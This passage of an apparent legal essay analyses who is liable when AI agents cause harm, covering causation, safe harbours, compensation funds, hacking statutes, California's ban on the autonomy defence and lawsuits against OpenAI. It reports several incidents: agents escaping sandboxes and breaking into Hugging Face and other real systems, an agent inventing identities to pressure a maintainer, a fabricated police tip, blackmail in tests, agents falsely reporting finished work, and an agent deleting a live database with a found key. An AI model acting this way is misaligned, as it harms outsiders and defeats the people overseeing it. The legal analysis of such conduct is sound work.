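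A careless person sometimes escapes liability because someone else later acted independently. If a builder leaves a ladder against a house and a passer-by uses it to climb in and murder the householder, the builder will not normally be liable for the murder. Lawyers say that the murder broke the chain of causation. According to the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré, another person's free, deliberate and informed act breaks the chain most clearly.

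An owner could say that its AI agent acted on its own. OpenAI's agents found a way out of the sandbox, discussed their plans in writing, and in at least one case went ahead with an attack after pausing to consider whether it was right. If human contractors had done this, OpenAI would say that the contractors had caused the harm.

To use this defence, the owner would have to treat the AI as a person for this purpose and as an object for every other. If the AI made a free and informed choice, it seems odd that nobody can sue it for that choice. If it is equipment, what it did was a malfunction, and a haulage firm cannot argue that its lorry's failing brakes broke the chain of causation between poor maintenance and a crash. The law currently classes AI systems as objects, so a court would be more likely to treat the AI's action as a malfunction.

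OpenAI might still be liable even if a court treated the agents like people. In 1962, three officers were supervising seven young offenders working on an island in Poole Harbour. The officers went to bed, and the boys took a yacht and damaged another one. The Home Office argued that it could not be liable for what other people had chosen to do. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), the House of Lords held that the damaged yacht's owner could sue the Home Office for the officers' carelessness. Although the boys acted freely, the officers were there to stop them, and boys who escape from an island are very likely to take a boat.

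A sandbox serves a similar purpose. When an owner leaves out a precaution and the harm it was meant to prevent occurs, the fact that whoever caused the harm acted independently is a poor excuse. The causation argument is much stronger when a person intervened, for example by removing the safeguards from a downloaded model and ordering it to attack a hospital.

### Useful work that liability might prevent

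If courts could make an owner pay for anything an AI system did, however strange, the owner could not estimate the cost in advance. A large developer might accept that risk, but a regional clinic that wants an AI system to schedule its appointments might not, particularly if insurers cannot price it either. Patients would then wait longer for appointments, and nobody would attribute the delay to liability law.

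This concern has influenced American policy. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, penalised a company called Rytr because its AI writing tool could generate fake reviews. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented. Zweifel-Keegan recounts in *A view from DC* that Ferguson warned that punishing a developer because others might misuse a general-purpose tool could discourage innovation. The FTC set aside the order against Rytr after Ferguson became chairman.

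The Rytr case differs from the Hugging Face breach because any fake reviews would have come from people who asked for them. The argument also supports limiting what owners pay more than it supports complete immunity. The clinic might well go ahead if it knew that its liability were capped at a fixed sum, or that meeting a list of safety duties would protect it. Such proposals partly excuse owners without leaving every victim to bear the loss.

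### Safe harbours for owners who meet set duties

A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from liability if they take specified steps. The legal scholar Omri Rachum-Twaig proposed one for AI-powered robots. He thinks existing tort law handles them badly because it relies on foreseeability, and these machines do unforeseeable things. He would add a few specific duties, such as monitoring the system, building in an emergency brake, and continuing to support and repair it after release.

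An owner who failed in any of these duties would be liable. One who met them all would be judged under ordinary tort law, which might well excuse the owner if the harm was unforeseeable. Rachum-Twaig calls the duties "quasi-safe harbors" because meeting them does not guarantee immunity. If a warehouse robot with a working stop button and up-to-date software crushed somebody's foot, the victim could still try to prove negligence. The victim wouldn't have to show that the harm was foreseeable if the owner had disabled the stop button.

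The scheme would be fairly hard on OpenAI, even though it is partly meant to protect owners from surprises. OpenAI could stop its tests at any time, and it made repairs after the outage on 4 July. But it was not running its software for monitoring the agents' written reasoning, so it would probably have failed the monitoring duty. Hugging Face could then have claimed compensation without showing that OpenAI should have foreseen the message board or the route the agents took.

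The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) describes a related 2025 bill, SB 813, which proposed a rebuttable presumption against liability for harm from certified AI models. Private organisations designated by the state's attorney general would certify the models. A victim could still win by rebutting the presumption, but would need evidence that outsiders often lack.

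Under fixed duties, companies know what the law requires of them, whereas negligence law is currently not very clear for frontier AI. But fixed duties go out of date. A list written in 2024 might have required developers to isolate a model from the internet, and a developer could have complied by using a sandbox that newer models can escape. Certification can be similarly weak if certifiers compete for customers by lowering their standards. A safe harbour therefore protects the public better if it is updated often and doesn't cover owners who knew that the listed precautions had stopped working.

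### Funds that pay victims without blaming anyone

A compensation fund avoids the dispute over blame by paying the victim from a common pool. Holmes observed in 1881 that a state could insure all its citizens against accidents, and in 1974 New Zealand did something close to this. A public scheme there compensates people for accidental injuries whether or not anyone was at fault, and in return they generally can't sue for those injuries.

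The United States has a narrower scheme for vaccines. Lawsuits in the 1980s led several manufacturers to stop making them, and Congress responded in 1986 with a programme that pays people who suffer certain injuries after vaccination. The money comes from a tax on each dose, set at 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents. Claimants do not have to prove that the vaccine was defective or that anyone was careless.

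*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, the 2019 paper that treats control as a condition of strict liability, proposes something similar for AI. It compares its "guarantee schemes" to those in financial regulation, such as the funds that repay depositors when a bank fails. Industry would provide at least part of the money, and the schemes would pay claims that are very hard or impossible to win in court. The paper's reasoning is close to the case for excusing owners, because it argues that courts cannot sensibly assign responsibility for unforeseeable harm and that the resulting uncertainty discourages innovation. But it still supports compensating the victim.

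The cost to each company need not be large. In an invented example, if AI systems caused $200 million of unforeseeable harm in a year and companies sold $100 billion of AI services, a levy of 0.2 per cent on sales would cover the harm. Through the fund, thousands of paying customers would share a loss that could ruin one victim.

A drawback of a flat levy is that careless companies pay the same rate as careful ones. A fund can charge more to companies with bad records, as insurers do, or pay the victim and then recover the money from any company at fault. A fund must also decide which losses to cover. New Zealand's scheme covers injuries to people, so a copy of it would not pay for rebuilding Hugging Face's machines. Claimants would still have to show that an AI system caused the loss, which is easier after a break-in with detailed logs than after a medical scan that a doctor and an AI both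 misread.

### An act that would be a crime if a person did it

American hacking law may already give an owner an excuse, although no legislature planned it. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) confirms in a note on rogue agents that a human who knowingly did what OpenAI's agents did would be committing a crime under the Act. But Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, points out that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in.

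The statute also lets victims sue to recover the cost of responding to an attack, assessing the damage and restoring systems, if the loss reaches $5,000 within a year. Hugging Face had almost exactly these costs, so the law would suit its claim very well if the company could prove intent.

But it is hard to find anyone who had the intent. The engineers who started the test meant the agents to attack the machines in the exercises and knew nothing about the attack on Hugging Face. The agents that used the stolen credentials did target Hugging Face, but they are not legal persons. The law normally treats a company as having the intentions of the people who act for it, and those people did not intend the attack on Hugging Face.

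Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI's staff knew the agents were likely to get out again after the outage. That might amount to recklessness, which means consciously ignoring a serious risk. Recklessness about causing damage is enough for one of the offences in the Act, but the person must still have accessed the computer intentionally. The Act also bars civil claims for the negligent design of software, which OpenAI could try to use against a complaint about how it built or trained its models.

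*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) raised the question for Anthropic as well as OpenAI, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the live systems of three organisations during security tests. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that the attack on Hugging Face had exposed gaps in the law against cyberattacks (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). Stanciuc reports Gabriel Weil's warning that agents might commit acts for which a person would be prosecuted, and that existing law might hold nobody liable for them.

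Taken literally, that is too strong, because a negligence claim does not require intent. But negligence law usually doesn't cover purely financial loss, which is most of what a break-in causes. Hacking law covers that loss but requires intent, which nobody had. A company in Hugging Face's position could therefore lose a claim under either law.

Trespass to goods does not reliably fill the gap. In most American states the defendant must have meant to interfere with the property, though not necessarily to harm it. Someone who takes the wrong coat from a restaurant still meant to take that coat, but OpenAI's staff did not mean to touch Hugging Face's servers. English law may be a little more generous to victims. In 1951 the Court of Appeal ruled that contractors did not have to pay for trespass when their digger hit an electric cable nobody had told them about, because they were entirely without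 fault. A victim could therefore argue that a careless owner would have to pay.

Although nobody designed this gap to protect AI companies, it creates a bad incentive by giving a company that knows little about what its agents are doing a better defence than one that watches them closely. Defenders of the excuse have no reason to want this result, since their case depends on what the owner could have foreseen, and an owner who avoids looking could usually have foreseen more by looking.

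### California's ban on the autonomy defence

California has rejected the broadest form of the excuse by statute. Under section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, which took effect on 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used artificial intelligence" that allegedly caused harm may not argue "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

The legislature was mainly trying to prevent a future problem. In June 2025 the California Senate Judiciary Committee could find no defendant who had won with such a defence, though it found one who had tried. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline called the chatbot a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this, seeing no difference between the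 chatbot and any other part of the airline's website, and awarded Moffatt 812 Canadian dollars, including fees.

Technology companies and the California Chamber of Commerce accepted the bill's purpose but opposed it because they feared a judge might read it as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved, including evidence the defendant needed. Amendments in September 2025 addressed this concern, as the California Legislature (2025) explained in its analysis of the final version. Under subdivision (c) of California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant can still raise any other defence, offer evidence about causation and foreseeability, and show that somebody else was partly at fault.

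If the stranger whose loyalty points the booking assistant spent sued the travel firm in California, the firm could not argue that the assistant had acted on its own. It could still argue that the points had disappeared before the assistant was switched on, that the AI company had hidden a known fault, or that no travel firm could have foreseen such a thing. The stranger would also have to prove every part of an ordinary claim, including carelessness if the claim was for negligence. One of the bill's supporters told the committee that the bill did not make a victim's case any easier to prove.

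Cofone's argument therefore remains available in California, because a defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable. It is less clear whether a defendant can argue that the AI's act broke the chain of causation. Subdivision (c) permits evidence about causation, and a developer might try to present the AI's independence as such evidence. But the subdivision preserves only *other* defences, so a court would probably not let a defendant present the barred defence as an argument about causation. A developer could more safely argue that a human, such as a user who removed the safeguards, had broken the chain.

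The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) calls the law a "simple but powerful guardrail". The law is simple, but its power depends on the rest of liability law, because it removes one defense without giving victims a new claim.

### LASST v OpenAI

The September suit against OpenAI by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) may be the first test of section 1714.46 in a case about rogue agents. It appears to be the first public case of its kind against an AI developer, according to a CNBC report cited in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). The defendants are OpenAI's operating company and the OpenAI Foundation.

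LASST is not the victim of the break-in, so it cannot sue directly under California's computer-crime law. It relies instead on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties sue over business practices that are unfair or break another law. LASST alleges that OpenAI broke the computer-crime law by accessing Hugging Face's systems, taking data and introducing a "computer contaminant", a term that covers malicious code.

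To sue in this way, LASST must have lost something itself. It says its staff gave up dozens of hours of other work to brief regulators and the public about the breach. There is precedent for this argument. In 2023 the Supreme Court of California let a doctors' association sue an insurer under the same law because the association's staff had spent time responding to the insurer's policy.

The harder part is proving knowledge. Section 1714.46 stops OpenAI from blaming the agents, but the computer-crime law still requires knowledge, so LASST has to show what people at OpenAI knew. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that the complaint alleges employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or in "willful blindness", meaning they deliberately avoided finding out. The complaint cites OpenAI's decisions to switch off safeguards and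 to give the agents tasks they could not solve as intended.

OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission weeks earlier, which partly supports the allegation but does not show that staff knew agents were inside Hugging Face's computers. Some agents wrote that what they were doing was hacking, and LASST would be in a much stronger position if a court treated their notes as the company's own knowledge. A court would treat a human employee's knowledge that way, but it has no settled basis for doing so with software.

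LASST wants an injunction forbidding OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without authorisation, directly or through AI agents. It also asks for its legal fees but not for damages, which the Unfair Competition Law does not provide. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, hopes an injunction would push OpenAI and its competitors to change how they develop models. OpenAI accepts that the breach was serious and says it has taken steps in response, but it rejects the suit entirely. By early December 2026 the court had apparently not ruled on the case.

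Even if LASST won, OpenAI would not have to pay for Hugging Face's repairs. Hugging Face is not a party to LASST's claim, though it could bring its own. According to Bot Mutiny, Whitmer told WIRED there were "structural reasons" for Hugging Face's inaction. A ruling on what OpenAI knew would still matter to later victims, because the same requirement would apply to a claim for money.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

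Senators Hawley and Murphy would close the intent gap by changing the federal hacking statute. Hawley summed up the principle as "if you break it, you pay for it" at the Senate hearing on 30 September, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). The bill is more lenient: it sets one test for the operator who runs an AI agent and another for its developer, and neither has to pay for every break-in.

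The fullest description of the tests is in a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to provide reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could prosecute either.

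The bill's test for developers is close to negligence. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley had earlier described the bill as making AI firms liable for "reckless" design and users liable for reckless deployment. A developer that should have known of a danger but never considered it is careless but not reckless, so the bill's test appears easier for victims to meet than the one he announced.

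Suppose the travel firm's booking assistant broke into a hotel's reservation system to find a cheaper room. The travel firm would probably not be liable, since it had no idea that the assistant might do this. The AI company would be liable if it knew that its model could hack and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. In July, OpenAI was both operator and developer. It knew that its agents could hack, because it was measuring that ability, so the dispute under the developer's test would be over whether its safeguards were reasonable.

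The bill therefore keeps part of the excuse. A developer with reasonable safeguards would owe nothing even if its agent caused a disaster, but it could no longer defend itself by saying that nobody in the company had intended the attack. That seems a sensible change for civil claims, because it makes liability depend on something the developer can control. It is harder to justify in criminal cases, because "should have known" is a low standard for a law that could send executives to prison.

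Ohm went further and asked Congress to impose strict liability on developers and deployers when an AI-related cyberattack causes death or serious physical injury, and to let people sue when an AI agent commits an attack. Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would also make developers pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

### "Rogue" agents and the case for relying on existing law

Ferguson now criticises how companies talk about their agents. At an event on 25 September, he said that describing AI agents as if they were people helps shield companies from the consequences of what they did. He argued that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" The following week, news reports confirmed that his agency was formally investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR.

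The comparison with a tool works well for an agent that follows a harmful order, but less well for the cases in dispute, because nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, makes the point better by asking how the system got the power to cause harm. In April, a coding agent running on one of Anthropic's models was working for PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The agent hit a problem with its credentials, found a key to the company's cloud account in an unrelated file, and used the key to delete the storage volume that held the live database.

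Calling this agent rogue explains very little. Somebody had left the key where the agent could read it, and the key let anyone who held it delete live data. These ordinary human decisions contributed to the loss along with the agent's surprising one, and a court can examine them without deciding whether an AI can be to blame. Ferguson says that "audit trails tell the real story", and records of who gave an agent which permissions would help a court do that.

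Ferguson also thinks it is too early for new laws. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and Ohm agrees that this power and state tort law could both be used against AI companies. But private parties cannot sue under the FTC's statute, and an order that makes a developer improve its safeguards does not reimburse a company that has already paid for repairs.

The rest of the Trump administration takes a similar position. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". On 29 September AI executives signed a commitment at the White House that President Trump called "morally binding". Ten days later the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to report incidents promptly and repair any harm, after Anthropic disclosed that its models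 had sent a false tip to the police during testing.

None of these statements excuses the owner. Bessent's, taken at face value, is closer to strict liability than the standards most courts now apply. But *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that lawmakers and legal experts who want to hold AI companies to account for their agents' break-ins may find no clear way to do so under current law. A moral commitment gives Hugging Face no legal basis to sue, and a company can refuse an instruction to repair harm unless a law backs it.

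After hearing about the break-ins, House Democrats signalled in early December that they would investigate AI companies and seek new rules, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). More enforcement would help where a company deceived its customers or ignored a known danger, but not where the statute requires an intention that no human had, a requirement only Congress can change.

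## Can owners foresee behaviour they did not intend?

A claim under the hacking statutes depends on what someone intended, but most other claims depend at least partly on what the owner knew or should have expected. Courts judge this as of the day the owner acted, so the order of events matters. A company that tested hacking agents in August 2026 could have read about several accidents that were still unreported in April.

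### What developers published before July 2026

OpenAI wrote about its boat-racing program about ten years ago, so developers have long known that trained systems find shortcuts nobody intended. The program harmed no one, and that case alone gave developers little reason to expect anything worse than a wasted test.

Stronger warnings came in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card, a developer's report on a model's abilities, risks and test results. According to the publisher O'Reilly, Anthropic's models had tried to contact the police when someone asked them to do something that might be illegal. In staged experiments, Claude had also threatened to blackmail a user who planned to turn it off, doing so in 84 per cent of runs in one version of the test. In a passage quoted by the technology site BGR, Anthropic advised caution in giving the model "high-agency instructions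 in ethically sensitive scenarios", which roughly means telling it to act boldly on its own judgment where somebody may be doing wrong.

In the experiment with 16 models that the Law Commission describes, other companies' models behaved similarly, and some broke an express instruction. According to *‘Maybe me too’* (Rogelberg, 2026), Anthropic said in May 2026 that it had fixed the problem in Claude.

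These tests took place in fictional settings, and the victims were mostly people the model supposedly worked for. Warnings about hacking focused instead on what malicious people might do with the models, which The Economist recalls was the worry when Anthropic released Mythos in April 2026. By early summer a developer could have read that models sometimes cheat, deceive and disobey, and separately that they had become good at breaking into computers. A developer could easily have connected the two, but none of these warnings described a real attack on an outsider.

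### Agents of Chaos

For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues set up six AI agents with real tools in February 2026 and let twenty AI researchers spend two weeks trying to break them. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, a model that anyone can download, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, its own virtual computer, an email account and a place in a group chat. The team did not restrict the agents' use of tools, and the agents could rewrite their own standing instructions.

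Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information and ran destructive commands. One agent was trying to keep a secret but had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its whole email program without properly checking that the secret was gone. In several cases, agents reported finishing jobs they had not finished.

Shapira and colleagues went looking for failures, so it is not very surprising that they found them. Most of the relevant guardrails were missing, so the agents had few to breach. The paper presents eleven representative cases and no overall failure rate, and it also describes attacks that the agents resisted, such as a request for help with forging emails. The agents rarely took the initiative and usually asked for detailed instructions, even when their owners told them to act independently. Deployers therefore had good warning from the study that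 an agent with wide permissions might leak data or damage its owner's systems, but much less warning that one might attack a company nobody had mentioned.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

After OpenAI came forward on 21 July, Anthropic reviewed the records of 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests in which a model could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a Claude model broke into the real systems of an outside organisation in six of those runs. Four of the six involved the same organisation, so Anthropic counts three incidents.

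Anthropic expected these tests to be sealed off and told the models they had no internet access. But because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, the guardrail was misconfigured and the connection was open, so no model had to break out to reach the internet.

In the four related runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and found a real company with the same name. It took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Its written reasoning shows that it recognised the system as real, yet it continued in all four runs. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real computers within about an hour. It had reasoned early on that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation. In the remaining incident,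 an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company was real.

Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. That fits the runs in which the model had good reason to think everything was simulated, but it fits the four Opus runs less well. Anthropic also accepts that checking the connections beforehand and watching the logs live, both ordinary precautions, would have exposed the problem sooner. The earliest incident, in April, went unnoticed for about three months.

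Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That rate is a poor guide to how a model behaves once it finds an open connection, because many of the runs may never have had one.

### The UK AI Security Institute's open test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, got clearer evidence on this question by accident. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models and deliberately gave them internet access so that they could download tools. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in ten of the runs took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

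The most serious case was an attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers and used invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. A human maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it admits that several cases came close to causing it.

No agent escaped from its sandbox. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and explains that nobody had been sure models with safety training needed this guardrail. In some runs, a badly configured prompt also made the challenge look impossible to solve legitimately, but agents misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

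AISI says it did not anticipate that agents would use their internet access against real people. But it also says it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. An owner who has considered and accepted a risk can hardly call it unforeseeable, though they may have underestimated how serious the harm could be.

Agents acted against outsiders in about 8 per cent of AISI's runs, nearly two thousand times the rate in Anthropic's review. The tests differed in too many ways for an exact comparison, but the gap suggests that a low rate across mostly sealed tests is weak evidence that the rate would be low in an open one.

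### Meta's disclosure

Meta disclosed its incident on 5 August, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026). Meta was testing the hacking ability of its Muse Spark 1.1 model, again with Irregular, and a misconfiguration had again left the internet connection open. The model exploited a security flaw and broke into an outside organisation's systems. Meta confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026) but gave few details at first, and the number of runs is not known. Irregular told Reuters, in a report carried by The News, that this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, and that no model had escaped a sandbox.

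Both companies' incidents involved the same tester and the same fault, so they count as roughly one piece of evidence about how often such tests go wrong. They are stronger evidence about how models behave, because the companies had trained their models separately and both companies' models used the open connection to attack somebody.

After Anthropic's announcement, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern, but that the risk was "no longer hypothetical". Two more disclosures followed within about a week. A developer that runs hacking tests today would find it very hard to claim it had never heard of the danger.

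### The false police tip

Anthropic disclosed a stranger case on 9 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's report. Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. In July it reached a page about an unsolved murder that had a police tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.

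The tip was marked as spam, and no investigator received it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it.

Anthropic evidently expected harmless browsing. It told the model not to log in, open accounts, buy things, give personal data or submit anything destructive, but it did not forbid filling in forms. Anthropic treats this omission as a gap in its instructions, so this too is better described as a missing guardrail than a broken one, although a strict reader might call a false murder tip destructive and therefore already forbidden.

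### Rane's foreseeability paradox

Anthropic could have found its three incidents much earlier, because it already held the records that revealed them. It began its review on 23 July and had identified all three by the next day. In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane offers an explanation for such delays. She argues that people cannot predict harmful AI behaviour by instinct, and that those who could learn to predict it, given time and resources, currently have the least incentive to do so. Searching for dangerous tendencies costs a developer money and may create evidence against it, when it could otherwise say that the behaviour was a surprise.

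OpenAI did not run its monitoring software on the July tests, and Anthropic searched only after a competitor's accident. Both facts fit this account. But Anthropic did search, and it told the affected organisations it could reach, none of which had noticed anything. Developers clearly have some reasons to look, such as protecting their reputations, even if the law gives them too few.

Rane would make each party's responsibility depend on how it behaved given what it knew about the system's tendencies. Regulators would require developers to test their models and publish the results. Courts would presume that AI behaviour is less predictable than human behaviour, but a developer could rebut this presumption with published analyses and independent tests.

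### What users can see

Rane also explains why users are worse placed than developers to predict a chatbot's behaviour. People predict one another by drawing on shared biology and experience. Because a chatbot sounds like a person, users predict its behaviour the same way, and the method fails without warning. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't solve this, because models can give persuasive explanations that have little to do with how they reached a decision.

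Rane gives the example of a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, where Tesla argued that the driver should have been paying attention and stepped in. In 2025 the jury held Tesla liable but put two-thirds of the fault on the driver, so Rane is only partly right that it found this argument unconvincing. The verdict means that users do not escape responsibility merely because the developer knows more.

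The events of July are better evidence. By 24 July Anthropic knew that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems during a test. AISI's agents, most of them running on the same model, began attacking outsiders the next day, and Anthropic did not publish its findings until 30 July. AISI is about as expert as any user, and it was still surprised. OpenAI could chart how cheating increased during training by reviewing its own records, which its customers never see. Customers also normally use a model with its public safeguards on, so it may seem safer to them than it would be without those safeguards.

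Owners can still foresee some unintended behaviour. *Agents of Chaos* shows that outsiders can discover a good deal in two weeks, and a business that plans to let an agent handle payments could run a smaller version of that test. A deployer also knows things the developer doesn't, such as which passwords have been left in its files.

### The act, the route and the kind of harm

Whether an owner could have foreseen an accident depends on how precisely the owner had to predict it. The exact act is almost always unforeseeable, whether a person or an AI system commits it. No one at Anthropic, for example, could have predicted that a model would invent a witness to a particular murder in Philadelphia.

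Owners can sometimes foresee how a system will get around its guardrails. After its experience in May and June, OpenAI could have predicted more attempts to get around the sandbox, though not the particular flaws involved. AISI had less warning that an agent would create false identities.

Negligence law requires only that the kind of harm be foreseeable, and the evidence for that is much stronger. Anthropic, like OpenAI, meant to seal off its hacking tests, so it had evidently considered that agents might break into outside computers. AISI allowed internet access, but it was still plainly foreseeable that an agent with that access and orders to attack something might attack the wrong target.

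The false tip is a closer case. Anthropic's tests in 2025, in which models tried to contact the police, are a weak precedent because those models were reacting to apparent wrongdoing, whereas Haiku made up a sighting to complete a task. A simpler reason to call the harm foreseeable is that language models often invent facts, and a model that performs tasks on random live websites will eventually fill in a form.

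Hindsight makes unintended behaviour look easier to foresee than it was. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy warns companies that jurors may treat unexpected AI conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski found support for this concern in a 1995 experiment about a city's decision not to pay for a precaution against flooding. Only about a quarter of those who judged the risk in advance wanted the precaution, but more than half of those who knew that a flood had followed thought the city negligent. A fair court would therefore give most weight to documents written before the accident.

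### When a published warning becomes a known propensity

A system card would help a court establish what a developer knew. Under the animal rules, it can be hard to show that a keeper knew of a dangerous tendency, because owners rarely put such things in writing. A developer that has published a warning about a behaviour cannot deny that it knew of the risk.

The warning must still concern the kind of harm that occurred. Anthropic's blackmail tests would support a claim by an executive whom Claude blackmailed at work, though Anthropic could object that the tests were artificial. They would add little to a claim by a stranger whose computers Claude attacked. The July report fits that stranger's case much more closely, at least if the attack happened in a similar test. It would prove Anthropic's knowledge from 24 July, but a deployer's only from 30 July at the earliest. A user who never read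 it would probably avoid liability under the Animals Act, which requires actual knowledge.

Anthropic's announcement that it had fixed the blackmail problem could help either side. It shows that the company knew about the behaviour, but also gives some reason to think the danger has passed, as when a keeper has trained a dog to stop biting. Deployers who relied on the announcement would have a better excuse than Anthropic.

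If their warnings can be used as evidence against them, developers may publish fewer. O'Reilly praised Anthropic's openness in 2025 and thought most developers would have preferred to keep quiet. Platformer notes that OpenAI did not have to publish as much as it did about the Hugging Face breach. But LASST relied heavily on OpenAI's report for its complaint, according to Bot Mutiny, and Representative Greg Casar used the companies' disclosures to demand more information from Anthropic. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also sued OpenAI. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that Bonta blames a lack of safeguards. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, quotes the company's objection that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI".

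Ignoring disclosures would be a poor solution, because victims would lose some of their best evidence. Negligence law already holds developers to what a reasonable search would have found, and legislatures can make everyone report serious incidents. American aviation law offers a further compromise. Lawyers cannot use the safety board's conclusions about an air crash in a suit for damages, but they can prove the underlying facts by other means. It would also help if courts treated a warning as proof that a developer knew about a danger, but not that it was careless. Telling customers about a danger is a useful precaution, even if the developer needed to take others.

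### What LASST says OpenAI knew

According to Law360, LASST alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control, which is a stronger claim than that it was generally aware of risk. The complaint relies on the order of events, in which agents had reached the internet by 26 May and taken administrator control of an internal service on 26 June, before OpenAI resumed testing.

OpenAI's technical report describes two earlier episodes that look even more like the later attack. On 13 May, an agent in training used someone's exposed Hugging Face credential to search for a missing file. On 26 May, agents used similar credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence connecting the second episode with the July break-in, but it accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

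Anyone who knew about these episodes could have foreseen this kind of harm. It is less clear whether anyone at OpenAI knew about them at the time, because investigators may have found the misuse of the credentials only afterwards. OpenAI says its staff saw warnings in May and June about the message board, internet access and suspicious network activity. Those warnings support a negligence claim more than LASST's claim, which requires knowledge.

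LASST also cites later disclosures that OpenAI's agents had probed other targets, including government websites. Those disclosures support the claim that the agents were dangerous, but they cannot by themselves show what OpenAI knew when it restarted the tests.

### What would be truly unforeseeable

An owner should be able to call an act unforeseeable if nothing in published research or its own records pointed to that kind of harm from a similar system, and a reasonable test would not have revealed the danger. None of the summer's attacks on computers clearly meets this standard. The attempt by AISI's agent to manipulate a real person comes closest, because AISI had never seen this before. But researchers had been publishing accounts of models blackmailing fictional people for more than a year.

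A truly unforeseeable harm would probably involve a danger unknown to science. Suppose an AI system that runs an office block's ventilation discovers that pulsing the fans saves electricity. The pulses produce a faint hum, which causes seizures in a neighbour whose condition no doctor has yet described. The owner could honestly say that nobody would have thought to test for this. If the system harmed another neighbour in the same way after doctors had published the case, that neighbour would have a much stronger claim.

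## Developer, deployer or user: which of them is the owner?

One company runs the ventilation in that office block, so the neighbour knows whom to sue. Most AI agents depend on products from several companies, each of which could have foreseen and prevented different things. The case of PocketOS, a small company whose coding agent deleted its live database in April 2026, shows how hard it can be to decide which of them is the owner.

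### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS's founder, Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The company was using Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Cursor's maker, Anysphere, has since renamed the tool Grok Build. On 24 April the agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, where developers test changes away from live data. To get past a problem with its login details, it deleted a storage volume, using a token (a key that lets software give commands to an online service) from an unrelated file. The deletion took nine seconds and a single command to Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data.

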